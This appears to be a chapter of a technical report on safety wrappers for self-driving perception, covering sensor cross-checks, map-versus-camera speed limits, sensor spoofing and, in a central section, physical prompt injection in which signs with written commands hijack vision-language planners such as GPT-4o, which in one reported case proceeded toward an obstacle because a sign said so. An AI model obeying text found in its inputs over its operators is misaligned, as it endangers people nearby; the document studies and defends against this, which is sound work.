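Lidar and radar can each help confirm that a detected object has a physical body. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional set of points. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarser. Lidar could reveal that a stop sign projected onto a tree, like the phantoms that fooled a Tesla in 2020, has no board behind it. It might also find a board of the right size and height where the camera reports no sign, which would be a clue to a hiding attack.

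Neither sensor can generally read the number on the board, because print has almost no depth. A speed-limit sign altered with tape therefore passes the check. A poster on the back of a van may also pass, unless the wrapper checks whether the surface is too large for a sign or is moving. Not every car has these sensors. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* ("camera versus sensor fusion"), contrasts Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, with Waymo and most other companies, which combine several types of sensor, and says neither approach reliably recognises unusual situations.

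A second perception model can read the number and catch mistakes that only the first makes, but like SPROUT's checkers, it will miss an attack that transfers to it. Two models trained on similar images can also share ordinary errors. For example, both may misread electronic signs if the training images contained few of them.

A second model is more useful if it does a different job from the first. A designer could train one to estimate the likely speed limit from the street alone, with the sign masked out of the image, so that tape on the sign could not affect the estimate. The estimate would be too imprecise to replace the sign reading, but it could still reveal an error of 50 mph.

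### How production cars combine map and camera

Intelligent speed assistance shows drivers the current speed limit and either warns them or slows the car if it exceeds that limit. All new cars sold in the European Union have had to include it since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers determine the limit from observed signs, map data or both. Van der Laan and colleagues say that current systems typically combine the two.

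The system must recognise a numerical speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. In a drive on public roads, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar. One test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks using a camera or real-time information from other vehicles, not just a stored map.

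Manufacturers must keep the system this reliable for 14 years and offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A car can therefore meet these requirements with a map that is almost a year old, and the map will be older if the owner doesn't install the updates.

These accuracy requirements cover only signs in good condition, not signs that are significantly damaged, including by vandalism, or partly covered by dirt, snow or leaves. A car could misread every taped sign it passed and still be approved, so approval is no evidence that it resists altered signs. The exclusion is reasonable for a system that assists a driver who remains responsible for the speed.

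Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published a test of three production cars in June 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's staff drove a little over 4,500 miles over more than three weeks. They measured the share of distance for which the cars displayed the correct speed limit, and how often the cars displayed the correct limit when it changed.

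| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures differ so much because an error at a change may last only a short distance. Suppose a 100-kilometre route has 40 limit changes, and a car gets 10 of them wrong but corrects itself after 500 metres each time. It displays the wrong limit for 5 kilometres, so it scores 95% by distance but only 75% at changes. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored the delays of up to two seconds that the rules allow, so those delays do not explain the gap.

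The score at changes is more relevant to a wrapper than the distance score, because an altered sign does its damage when the car reads it. The distance score mostly covers stretches where nothing new happens.

Both sources of evidence seem to have contributed to the errors. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and also had trouble with LED signs. Its errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, whereas the BMW made fewer but much larger errors. A plausibility check can easily catch a large error but not a 10 mph one, so the BMW's errors might be easier to remove.

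All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, quotes a Thatcham engineer who wants manufacturers to filter out such readings. The engineer has a strong case, because this is about the simplest check there is, and a false limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration if adaptive cruise control follows it. International rules for more advanced driver assistance already include part of this check. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that those systems may not assist above the highest limit in the country. The engineer's filter would have stopped an 85 mph reading in Britain, but not in the United States, where a toll road in Texas has that limit.

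Safety ratings are beginning to cover limit changes. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, awarded points for exceeding 80% on each of the two measures. By Thatcham's figures, the MG would not exceed 80% at limit changes. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP is also moving to about 1,200 miles of road testing per car, in at least three countries.

### The camera reads 85 and the map shows 35

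Suppose a car on a residential street reads a sign as 85 mph, as the Teslas did in McAfee's tape test, but its map gives a limit of 35 mph. The wrapper could always trust the camera, always trust the map or always take the lower number. The table applies these rules to this case and four others.

| Situation | Camera | Map | Trust the camera | Trust the map | Take the lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
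| Taped 35 sign, residential street | 85 | 35 | 50 too fast | Correct | Correct |
| New limit of 25, old map | 25 | 35 | Correct | 10 too fast | Correct |
| New limit of 45, old map | 45 | 35 | Correct | 10 too slow | 10 too slow |
| False 15 sign on a 70 mph motorway | 15 | 70 | 55 too slow | Correct | 55 too slow |
| Taped 25 sign at roadworks, old map | 45 | 35 | 20 too fast | 10 too fast | 10 too fast |

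Taking the lower number works well on the residential street, but on the motorway it lets anyone with a convincing false sign slow the traffic. The European rules limit braking by speed assistance to 3 metres per second squared and let the driver override it. Even at that rate, a car would slow from 70 to 15 mph in about eight seconds, while the drivers behind it would see no reason to brake.

In the roadworks case, all three rules fail because neither source gives the correct limit. The wrapper might do better if it recognised cones or a works vehicle and treated the limit as unknown.

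A better rule is based on how each conflict is likely to arise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the map gives a limit of 35 at a million signs and is right at 98% of them. Of the 20,000 places where it is wrong, 40% have a real limit of 25 and one in 10,000 has a real limit of 85. The camera misreads 1% of signs. When it misreads a 35 sign, it reads 25 in 20% of cases and 85 in 5%. The calculation leaves out the rare cases in which both sources are wrong.

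| Camera reading where the map gives 35 | Map right, camera wrong | Map wrong, camera right | Chance that the camera is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 490 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 1,960 | 7,920 | 80% |

The wrapper should therefore reject the 85 but accept the 25, even though the camera and the map are equally reliable in both cases. By the same reasoning, a reading of 15 on the motorway is almost certainly false, while a reading of 50 may well come from roadworks.

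In the original case, the wrapper should reject the 85 and keep the 35. The houses support the lower limit, and slow traffic would support it further. If the car had no map, the road type alone would be enough to reject 85, but the wrapper would not know the correct limit. Under the European rules, a system with no limit it can rely on must signal this to the driver, and it must put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays.

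The invented figures don't include deliberate attacks. Each altered sign adds a case where the map is right and the camera is wrong, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose a believable number. A 35 sign altered to read 45 would look like an ordinary change of limit. Checking signs against a map is therefore better at limiting the size of errors than at preventing them. That is still valuable, because driving 10 mph too fast is much less dangerous than driving 50 mph too fast.

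### Attacks on the checks themselves

Some attackers can also tamper with the second source of evidence. In lidar spoofing, an attacker sends false laser signals to make the sensor register points where there is no object. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues found that simple spoofing could not disrupt systems that combined lidar with a camera, because the false points did not match the camera's view. They then designed false points that were consistent with that view. All eight perception algorithms they tested were significantly vulnerable, including those that combined the two sensors.

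Duke University's *WARNING*, a news article about the study, reports that the false points could shift the apparent position of a nearby car by several metres. A camera image is flat, so it constrains an object's direction much more than its distance. The agreement between the sensors was therefore little evidence that the distance, which the attack targeted, was correct. The article suggests stereo cameras or data from nearby cars as remedies, but a stereo camera can also misjudge distance, and Khan and colleagues list fabricated data from other vehicles among the known attacks.

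Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors to make lidar report an obstacle that was not there or miss a real one. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues misled lidar object detection with a passive object on the road. They also built a program to check the detections, and it stopped the attack in all their tests. Only an adaptive test would show whether it also stops an attacker who knows about it.

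A single physical object can also fool several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar together and got past the cross-checks between them. If the sensors agree because of such an object, the wrapper may assign higher confidence to the wrong answer.

#### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the images from two lenses. It is a cheaper way than lidar to check whether a detected sign has a solid board. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that stripes and other repeated patterns can make these cameras place an object much closer or farther away than it is. The software has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other, and in a repeated pattern it can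 easily pick the wrong stripe.

The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Ordinary fences can cause the same kind of error.

The team found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. Both kinds of software had to solve the same matching problem with the same pair of images, so they could make the same mistake, though a designer might reasonably have expected different ones. The researchers' defence for conventional algorithms detects repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong distance. For AI systems, they changed the models rather than only adding training examples. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

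#### Tape over the sensors

An attacker can also tamper with the car's sensors instead of the scene. At VehicleSec 2026, a conference on vehicle security, researchers from Munich presented an attack that puts special tape over a lidar sensor or camera. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside and few owners check them. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), which covers sensor attacks studied at the Technical University of Munich, warns that even an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents.

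Unlike an altered sign, tape on a sensor travels with the car and can affect every scene. European speed-assistance systems must warn the driver when they detect a lasting obstruction of a sensor, but tape that leaves the image clear might not count as one. Comparing sensors should help if only one has tape on it. Comparing the measured positions of fixed objects with a detailed map should also help, since a lasting shift would affect all the objects.

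### What independence requires

As with the doubts for successive images, multiplying the error rates of two checks gives too low a figure if their errors have a common cause. Suppose each check misses 1% of false readings, and a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both. That shared cause alone lets 0.1% of false readings past both checks. Misses that coincide by chance bring the total to about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

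Two checks can fail for the same reason even if different companies supply them. Two cameras record the same sign, and two models may have been trained on the same images. Even a map, which seems much more independent, could eventually include the false limit from a taped sign if its supplier collects speed limits from the cameras of passing cars. The map would then match the altered sign and appear to confirm it. A designer therefore has to trace each piece of evidence back to its origin.

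Even a measured rate of shared errors is a poor guide to how well two checks resist deliberate attacks, because the attacker looks for cases in which both fail. It is more useful to ask what else the attacker would have to do to defeat the second check. Someone with a roll of tape can alter a sign in a minute, but cannot change a map that the supplier compiled from official records. Defeating a second camera model may take no extra effort if the attack on the first also works on the second.

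The check also has to measure the thing in doubt. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), a study of tampered sensor data, found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in cars with several sensors, where lidar became the critical component. It proposed a monitor for disagreement between sensors. This is encouraging for detecting obstacles, which both the camera and lidar can locate, but it does not carry over to the number on a speed-limit sign, which only the camera can read.

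To compare sensors, the wrapper needs to receive each sensor's detections separately. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own detections before another program combines them, so the wrapper can check them for conflicts. Early fusion merges the sensor data before detection, so the wrapper may receive only one answer with one confidence score. A designer who wants to compare sensors in an early-fusion system has to keep at least one separate channel.

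Khan and colleagues criticise researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend adding others without testing whether the combination would stop the attack. Only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed included real-world tests, and few examined combined sensors. A manufacturer has little basis for multiplying the error rates of two sources until it has tested its own combination against attacks on both.

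## Handling signs that give the machine instructions

The attacks described so far make a perception model report something false. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can also fail by reading a poster correctly and then following its instructions. A second camera or a lidar sensor is little help against this because the words really are there, so the wrapper has to check what the model does with them.

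### How a poster's words become a command

A sign classifier picks from a fixed list of signs, so a written order on a poster can at most cause a misreading. A vision-language model can interpret the words, which is much of its appeal for driving, because designers cannot list every improvised sign in advance.

Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo receives camera images, a written prompt and the car's recent path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that one part of the model turns the images into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside the prompt. Another part then produces steering and acceleration. Because the language model processes the developer's prompt and the images of the street together, it may give an order that appears in the images the same weight as the prompt. Security researchers call this prompt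 injection and first studied it in chatbots.

When a sign gives the model a command, the model may correctly report the words, people and obstacles and still choose the wrong action. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the scene text as "promoted from descriptive evidence to control authority". A wrapper that estimates uncertainty about the model's reading of the scene would detect little. Passers-by can usually read the words too, but they may not realise the words are meant for a machine.

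### The CHAI experiments

In the best-known study, *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added signs with written commands to scenes viewed by three research systems. DriveLM, a driving agent, answers a series of questions about six camera images and then picks an action such as braking. CloudTrack helps a drone find and follow a particular car. The third system chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing.

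The researchers ran each system with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. They assumed an attacker who knew the system's prompt and could query the model but not inspect it. They then searched automatically for signs that worked on many images of a scene. The same words could fail or succeed depending on how the sign looked, so a system that resists one version may still follow another.

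The paper's headline success rates are 81.8% for the driving agent, 72.8% for the drone landing and 95.5% for the tracker. The tracker figure does not match the paper's own results, which are 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models, or the conference slides by Burbano and colleagues, which give a maximum of 92%. UC Santa Cruz's news article, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1% for the drone landing.

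A fairer measure is how often the signs worked on images the search had not used, compared with how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when no sign was present.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent, street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone tracker, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
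| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Small robotic vehicle, printed signs | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

InternVL chose the wrong driving action in a third of cases without any attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without an attack but followed the signs much more often. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it was better at reading.

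The team parked a second robot in the robotic vehicle's path, so the correct response was to stop. In one case, GPT-4o described the obstacle, read the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The driving agent made a similar error when it chose to turn left while people were crossing.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving agent. Local people might not understand such a sign well enough to report it, and a filter that recognises only English commands would miss it.

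These figures do not measure how likely a car on the road is to obey a sign. The driving agent was a research system that answered questions about photographs, and the robotic vehicle was a small one tested in a university corridor. The researchers scored the model's answer to each image, so the results do not show whether a separate braking system would have prevented a crash. The simulated drone, however, flew its whole approach, and a sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

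### Newer tests

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Researchers published several further tests in 2026, though even the newest models in them date from 2025.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note on the table and asked three models to plan where to put a piece of fruit. GPT-4o produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The rate for GPT-4o is far below CHAI's, perhaps because the team wrote 20 notes in advance and did not tune them to each model. Some notes that claimed official authority worked on all three models, so a wrapper should give no weight to a text's claim to be official.

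Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested six older models on a small ground vehicle and reported attack success rates of 80% or more. The rates depended heavily on how legible the text was, falling from 81–99% at one metre to 5–36% at five metres. A car at 25 mph covers five metres in less than half a second, although larger lettering would be legible from farther away. Ling and colleagues note that these models are still too slow for safety-critical control and mostly assist other driving software.

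A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because the model may be ignoring helpful text too. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with both misleading text and helpful text, such as a warning that a machine was out of use. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but acted on only 3.7% of the helpful text. It could read the words but mostly left them out of its plans. A car that ignored text this way would resist malicious posters, but it would also drive past a "road closed" sign.

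There seems to be no published test of how a current model responds to written commands while driving a full-size car. The closest is *DrivingBench* (2026), in which vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla through a course of small cones in a car park, but it did not include misleading signs.

### Filtering or masking the text

The simplest defence is to keep the model from using scene text at all. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three versions of this: telling the model in its prompt to ignore any instructions in the scene, asking the same model in a separate call whether its plan followed the original order, and masking the text before the model received the image. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, though the amount varied between models. The researchers warn that these defences may interfere with tasks that require reading labels, and driving also requires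 reading text in the scene.

Chang and colleagues tested a filter that used a model to find and remove any instruction or warning in an image. With GPT-4o editing pictures, the filter reduced the success of misleading text to zero for all seven kinds of attack. It also reduced the use of helpful text to zero, from between 17% and 65% without the filter.

A gentler method replaces the text instead of deleting it. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) finds the words that seem to influence the model's answer, replaces them with two different unrelated texts, and checks whether the answers to the two edited images agree. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% on attacked images and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%. This method suits questions unrelated to the text, such as what object is in the picture. But if the question is whether the car may continue, a real "road closed" sign also influences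 the answer, and replacing its words would remove the warning.

Engineers with access to the model's internals can instead weaken the parts that carry information about written words. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that this brings large gains in object recognition and visual question answering without retraining. For a car, the designer would also need to measure how well the adjusted model still reads real signs. Results from one model may not carry over to another, according to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), so a designer who switches to another model has to test the defence again.

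### Accepting commands only from official signs

A wrapper could instead accept commands only from signs in the official set, which it would recognise by their shape, colours and symbols. A conventional sign classifier would read the signs, and the vision-language model would not be allowed to act on any other text, so a poster with an order on it would have no effect. No published work seems to have tested this rule against written commands, but the rule removes the route that CHAI used.

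However, an attacker can imitate an official sign, as in the phantom and poster attacks, so a wrapper that follows this rule still needs to check signs against maps and other evidence.

The rule also excludes people who have a good reason to direct traffic without an official sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works where designers know in advance whose instructions the system should follow, as with a smart speaker that accepts commands only from household members. But on a public street, a road worker, a police officer or a bystander at a crash may need to warn drivers.

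Radio messages could help with planned closures. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) suggests that vehicles and roadside equipment share information about roadworks when a sign is hidden from view. If the road authority signed such a message digitally, the car could verify who sent it, which it cannot do with a painted board. The message would probably come too late for an unplanned closure, such as one caused by a tree that fell five minutes ago.

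### Treating text as information

The wrapper can also let the model read all text but limit what that text may change. Conventional software handles a stop sign this way, since the sign supplies a fact and a rule written by the designers makes the car stop. The 2026 survey argues that sorting text into harmless and malicious is not enough, because a robot must also determine what a text is allowed to change, including whether it may change any safety rules.

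A car's designers could let unofficial text lower the car's speed, mark a lane as possibly closed or prompt a closer look, but never raise the speed limit, cancel a stop or override a red light. An attacker could still delay traffic with a false "road closed" sign, but could not use words to send a car into a crossing.

Chang and colleagues tested a more flexible version. One call to the model lists all the text in the image, a second judges whether that text is a legitimate warning or a distraction, and a third makes the plan. With GPT-4o, no kind of attack using misleading text succeeded in more than 5.3% of cases, and the system followed at least 80.7% of helpful text. In the comparison across models, GPT-5's use of helpful text rose from 3.7% to 97%.

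The judging step is essential. When the model only listed the text before planning, the success rate of misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5% to 29.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Copying the words out of the image can deliver the attack, because the planner then receives them as ordinary text. A wrapper should therefore send the planner a fixed code, such as "possible lane closure", instead of the original wording.

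Another weakness for driving is that once the judge accepts a text, the planner drops the user's instruction and follows only the text, so a single wrong judgement gives the sign complete control. The three calls also take time. Most of the measurements come from image editing, and the evidence on driving consists of two edited street scenes. The unprotected system obeyed an advertising billboard's direction to turn in one scene and ignored a "road closed" sign in the other, and the defence corrected both errors.

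*SAGE* (2026), a method for navigating roadworks, limits the model more tightly. Conventional software first computes several complete paths from the geometry of the scene. The vision-language model then proposes its own path, which is used only to indicate which computed path to prefer. SAGE was designed to make driving more accurate, but the same arrangement could limit the damage from a malicious sign, since the sign's words could at worst lead to a poor choice among paths that the car could physically follow.

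#### Using the model's explanation as a warning

In the robot arm study, the model's explanation mentioned the note in nearly every successful attack. A wrapper could search each explanation for references to text and send the matching plans for an extra check. This search would also flag many harmless plans, because models often mentioned a note and rejected it.

This only works if the explanation reflects what influenced the decision. *VLADriveBench* (2026) examines that link by replacing a driving model's written reasoning with other text of similar style and length, then checking whether the chosen path changes.

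### A collision check that can veto the plan

The CHAI robot had all the information it needed to stop. A separate program that compared the planned path with the positions of nearby objects would have rejected the plan if it had detected the obstacle. Because such a program does not read text, the wording on a sign cannot change its decision. It has to be able to block the plan without the vision-language model's approval.

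Asking a model to review its own plan, as Samarakoon and colleagues did, gives weaker protection. Their reviewer compared the plan with the operator's order, not with measured distances, and it received the same image, including the note.

A collision check cannot determine whether a clear road is the right one. It would have let the car follow the billboard's direction to turn if nothing was in the way. It also would not have stopped the drone tracker from following the wrong car, because the drone did not hit anything. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that directs a car off a cliff, where a check for obstacles alone would find none. The check therefore also has to confirm that there is drivable road ahead, and a map is needed to rule out illegal routes, such as the wrong way down a one-way street.

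### A handwritten "road closed, use other lane"

Suppose a road has collapsed behind a bend, and a worker has written "road closed, use other lane" on a board. At a junction, a police officer holds up a board that directs cars through a red light. Elsewhere, an attacker has put up a poster telling cars to drive on while people are crossing. The table gives the likely result of each rule if the wrapper uses no other evidence. We inferred these results from the rules and did not test them in an experiment.

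| Rule | Worker's board | Officer's board | Attacker's poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask all text | Car continues towards the collapse | Car waits at the red light | No effect |
| Official signs only | Car continues towards the collapse | Car waits at the red light | No effect |
| Text may only add caution | Car slows and treats its lane as closed | Car waits at the red light | No effect |
| Collision check only | Depends on the model, unless the check detects the missing road | Depends on the model; car stops for crossing traffic | Car stops for the people |

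The first two rules are unsafe at the collapsed road. The collision check is the only rule that stops the car for the people even if the model has decided to drive on for some other reason. Combining the last two rules works best, but it still does not get the car past the collapse or through the junction.

The two messages on the worker's board need different amounts of evidence. The car can act on "Road closed" even if the board looks improvised, because that is the cautious response and a mistake would only delay the car. "Use other lane" may send the car towards oncoming traffic, so before obeying it the wrapper should look for support such as cones, a works vehicle or other cars making the same move, and the collision check has to find the lane clear for the whole distance. An attacker could also put out cones, but they would not get a car past the collision check.

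The 2026 work-zone study found that temporary speed-limit signs were hard to classify with confidence, and that blur, glare and poor light could leave the software with only part of the text on an electronic message board. Missing words could change the meaning, as when the software reads "use other lane" but not "road closed", so the wrapper should treat incomplete text only as a reason to slow down and look again.

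The officer's board is harder, because an officer can lawfully overrule a traffic light. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues point out in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that human drivers recognise this authority from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades as well as signs. They list reports from 2024 of driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and of one that drove away from police officers during a stop. Driverless cars ignoring people in authority is therefore already a problem, even without an attacker.

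Vision-language models cannot yet determine whether a car should follow an officer's board by watching the officer, because in pilot tests reported in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), they did not interpret traffic gestures reliably enough for safety-critical decisions. Someone who is not an officer could also put on a high-visibility jacket and hold up a board. Until a car can verify an officer's authority, the wrapper can let a board stop the car, but it should ask a person to confirm before the car passes a red light on a board's instruction.

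## Choosing the automatic response: ignore, hold, slow or stop

At 30 mph, a car covers more than 13 metres every second. When it rejects a sign reading, there is often no time for a person to be consulted, so its designers have to choose the response in advance. Slowing down or stopping isn't always safe, because braking can cause crashes and people can exploit a car that always stops.

### Six possible responses

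The wrapper has six main options, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Condition it needs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reading | The car is safe without it | The car disobeys a real sign |
| Keep the last trusted value | The value is recent and the road hasn't changed | The car follows a limit that no longer applies |
| Substitute a cautious value | One direction of error is clearly safer | The car drives far below the speed of traffic |
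| Slow down and look again | Enough distance remains, and a second look can bring new evidence | Delay, or a collision from behind |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller doesn't need the doubtful input | The car loses functions, such as reading signs |
| Carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre | The car can reach a safe place to stop | The stopped car becomes an obstacle |

A stored value needs an expiry rule. Without one, a car that leaves a 70 mph road and rejects the first sign in a village would still apply the 70 mph limit there. The wrapper could drop the old value when the car turns onto another road, when the surroundings change or after a set distance. It also has to check each reading before the car stores it. Otherwise the "last trusted value" may come from a false sign.

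A substitute value works well for tyre grip, where assuming too little grip only lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead. Speed limits have no substitute value that is safe everywhere, since assuming 20 mph is cautious on an empty residential street but dangerous on a motorway.

Slowing down gives the wrapper more time. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. If the car has already slowed to 20 mph, the wrapper can put off the decision until the car is much closer to the stop line. The extra time helps only if it brings different evidence, such as a view of the crossing traffic, because more images of an altered sign may just produce the same error.

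### What ignoring does against each kind of attack

Ignoring a reading fully defeats only an appearing attack, such as a poster that makes the car report a stop sign that isn't there. The car should drive on, and it will if the wrapper ignores the report. When somebody has hidden a real stop sign, the wrapper has no report to ignore, so the car drives on when it should stop.

Ignoring a misread sign keeps the car from acting on the false reading, but the car still misses the real instruction. Suppose stickers make the model read a stop sign as "speed limit 45". If the wrapper ignores the reading, the car doesn't speed up, but it still runs the stop sign. If tape makes the model read a 35 limit as 85, ignoring the reading leaves the car at its previous limit, which may have been 55. A better response is to reject the reading but still report "unknown sign ahead" to the planning software, which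 can be designed to slow the car.

The wrapper may also reject a genuine sign by mistake. Ignoring a genuine stop sign has the same result as a hiding attack, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by adding just enough odd material to the sign that the wrapper rejects it. Ignoring rejected signs is therefore a poor default for stop signs, although it does little harm for parking signs.

### When to stop for a doubtful stop sign

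The choice depends on how likely the sign is to be false and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a detected stop sign is false, m the harm from running a real one, and s the harm from stopping needlessly.

- Stopping is a mistake only if the sign is false, so its expected cost is p × s.
- Driving on is a mistake only if the sign is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × m.

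The car should stop when p × s is less than (1 − p) × m. Rearranged, the rule is to stop when

p < m / (m + s).

If running a real stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, then m = 1,000, s = 1 and the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The car should stop even if the sign is 99% likely to be false, because stopping has an expected loss of 0.99 and driving on has an expected loss of 10.

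The value of m is a judgement about harm, and designers can make it easier to discuss by breaking it down. If one missed stop in 100 leads to a crash, m = 1,000 means a crash is as bad as 100,000 needless stops. Some people would put the figure higher, but that would hardly affect the decision at an ordinary junction, where the threshold is already close to 1.

A motorway changes both p and s. Stop signs hardly ever apply to motorway traffic, so one that the system detects is almost certainly a picture on a lorry, a sign on a neighbouring road or a deliberate fake. Stopping is also far more dangerous when the traffic behind is travelling at 70 mph. The table uses invented figures, with m at 1,000 throughout.

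| Place | p | s | Threshold | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with a stop sign on the map | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 |
| Side street with no stop sign on the map | 0.9 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Open motorway | 0.9999 | 100 | 0.909 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Motorway roadworks with slow traffic | 0.5 | 10 | 0.990 | 5 | 500 |

The car should stop everywhere except on the open motorway. The motorway exception is robust, because m would have to be about a million before stopping there became the better choice. At the roadworks, a worker may really be holding up a stop sign, and slow traffic makes stopping less dangerous. The wrapper therefore needs to recognise roadworks before it applies the motorway figures.

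Slowing down is a third option. Suppose it causes a loss of d and always reveals whether the sign is real. It is then better than stopping at once if d is less than p × s, and better than driving on if d is less than (1 − p) × m. On the side street, where d is 0.1, slowing down is the best of the three. On the open motorway, d might be 5 even for light braking, so driving on is still better. Slowing down is less useful than this calculation suggests if the second look at the sign sometimes gives the wrong answer.

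The rule can go wrong if the wrapper supplies the wrong kind of estimate. The Fraunhofer wrapper gives an upper bound on the probability of error, which is cautious for deciding whether to trust a reading. But when the decision is whether to ignore a stop sign, a high p favours driving on, so overstating p is the dangerous mistake. That decision needs a lower bound on p.

### Accepting more doubt when less is at stake

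The threshold in the stop-sign rule changes with the situation, and designers can apply the same idea to other readings. Groß and colleagues tested it in a simulation of one vehicle following another at 60 to 80 km/h. The follower has to keep a gap of at least

v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + a ρ)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L).

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and b_F and b_L are their braking rates. The follower's reaction time is ρ, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last term is the leader's braking distance.

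The leader's tyre grip can limit b_L. When it does, a leader travelling at 70 km/h stops in about 17.5 metres with a grip coefficient of 1.1, and in about 24 metres with a coefficient of 0.8. If the coefficient is known to be 0.8, the follower can drive 6.6 metres closer than if it has to assume 1.1. Underestimating the leader's grip is the dangerous error, because the follower then leaves too short a gap.

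The researchers compared four ways of handling an uncertain estimate. The simplest receives one grip value and one uncertainty estimate, and uses the worst case instead if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Another receives the full range of possible values with their probabilities, and picks a value that is cautious enough. The other two do the same but change the threshold with the situation, accepting a one-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous error while a driver is supervising and one in a million otherwise.

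| Information about grip | Average gap, fixed threshold | Average gap, threshold depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| None, worst case assumed | 14.7 m | – |
| Estimate with one general error figure | 13.7 m | – |
| Estimate with current uncertainty | 12.6 m | 12.3 m |
| Full range of values | 10.6 m | 10.4 m |

These figures are for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The best design shortened the worst-case gap by 4.3 metres, or about 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, every gap is 18.7 metres longer, so the same reduction is only about 13%.

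Most of the gain came from using the full range of values. Changing the threshold to suit the situation shortened the gap by only 1–3%. One likely reason is that the simulation gave the errors a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so accepting ten times the risk reduces the safety margin only from about 4.75 to 4.26 standard deviations. Groß and colleagues found that an adjustable threshold helps most when the model is less accurate. If the model is very inaccurate and the threshold is strict, the estimate is no better than assuming the worst case.

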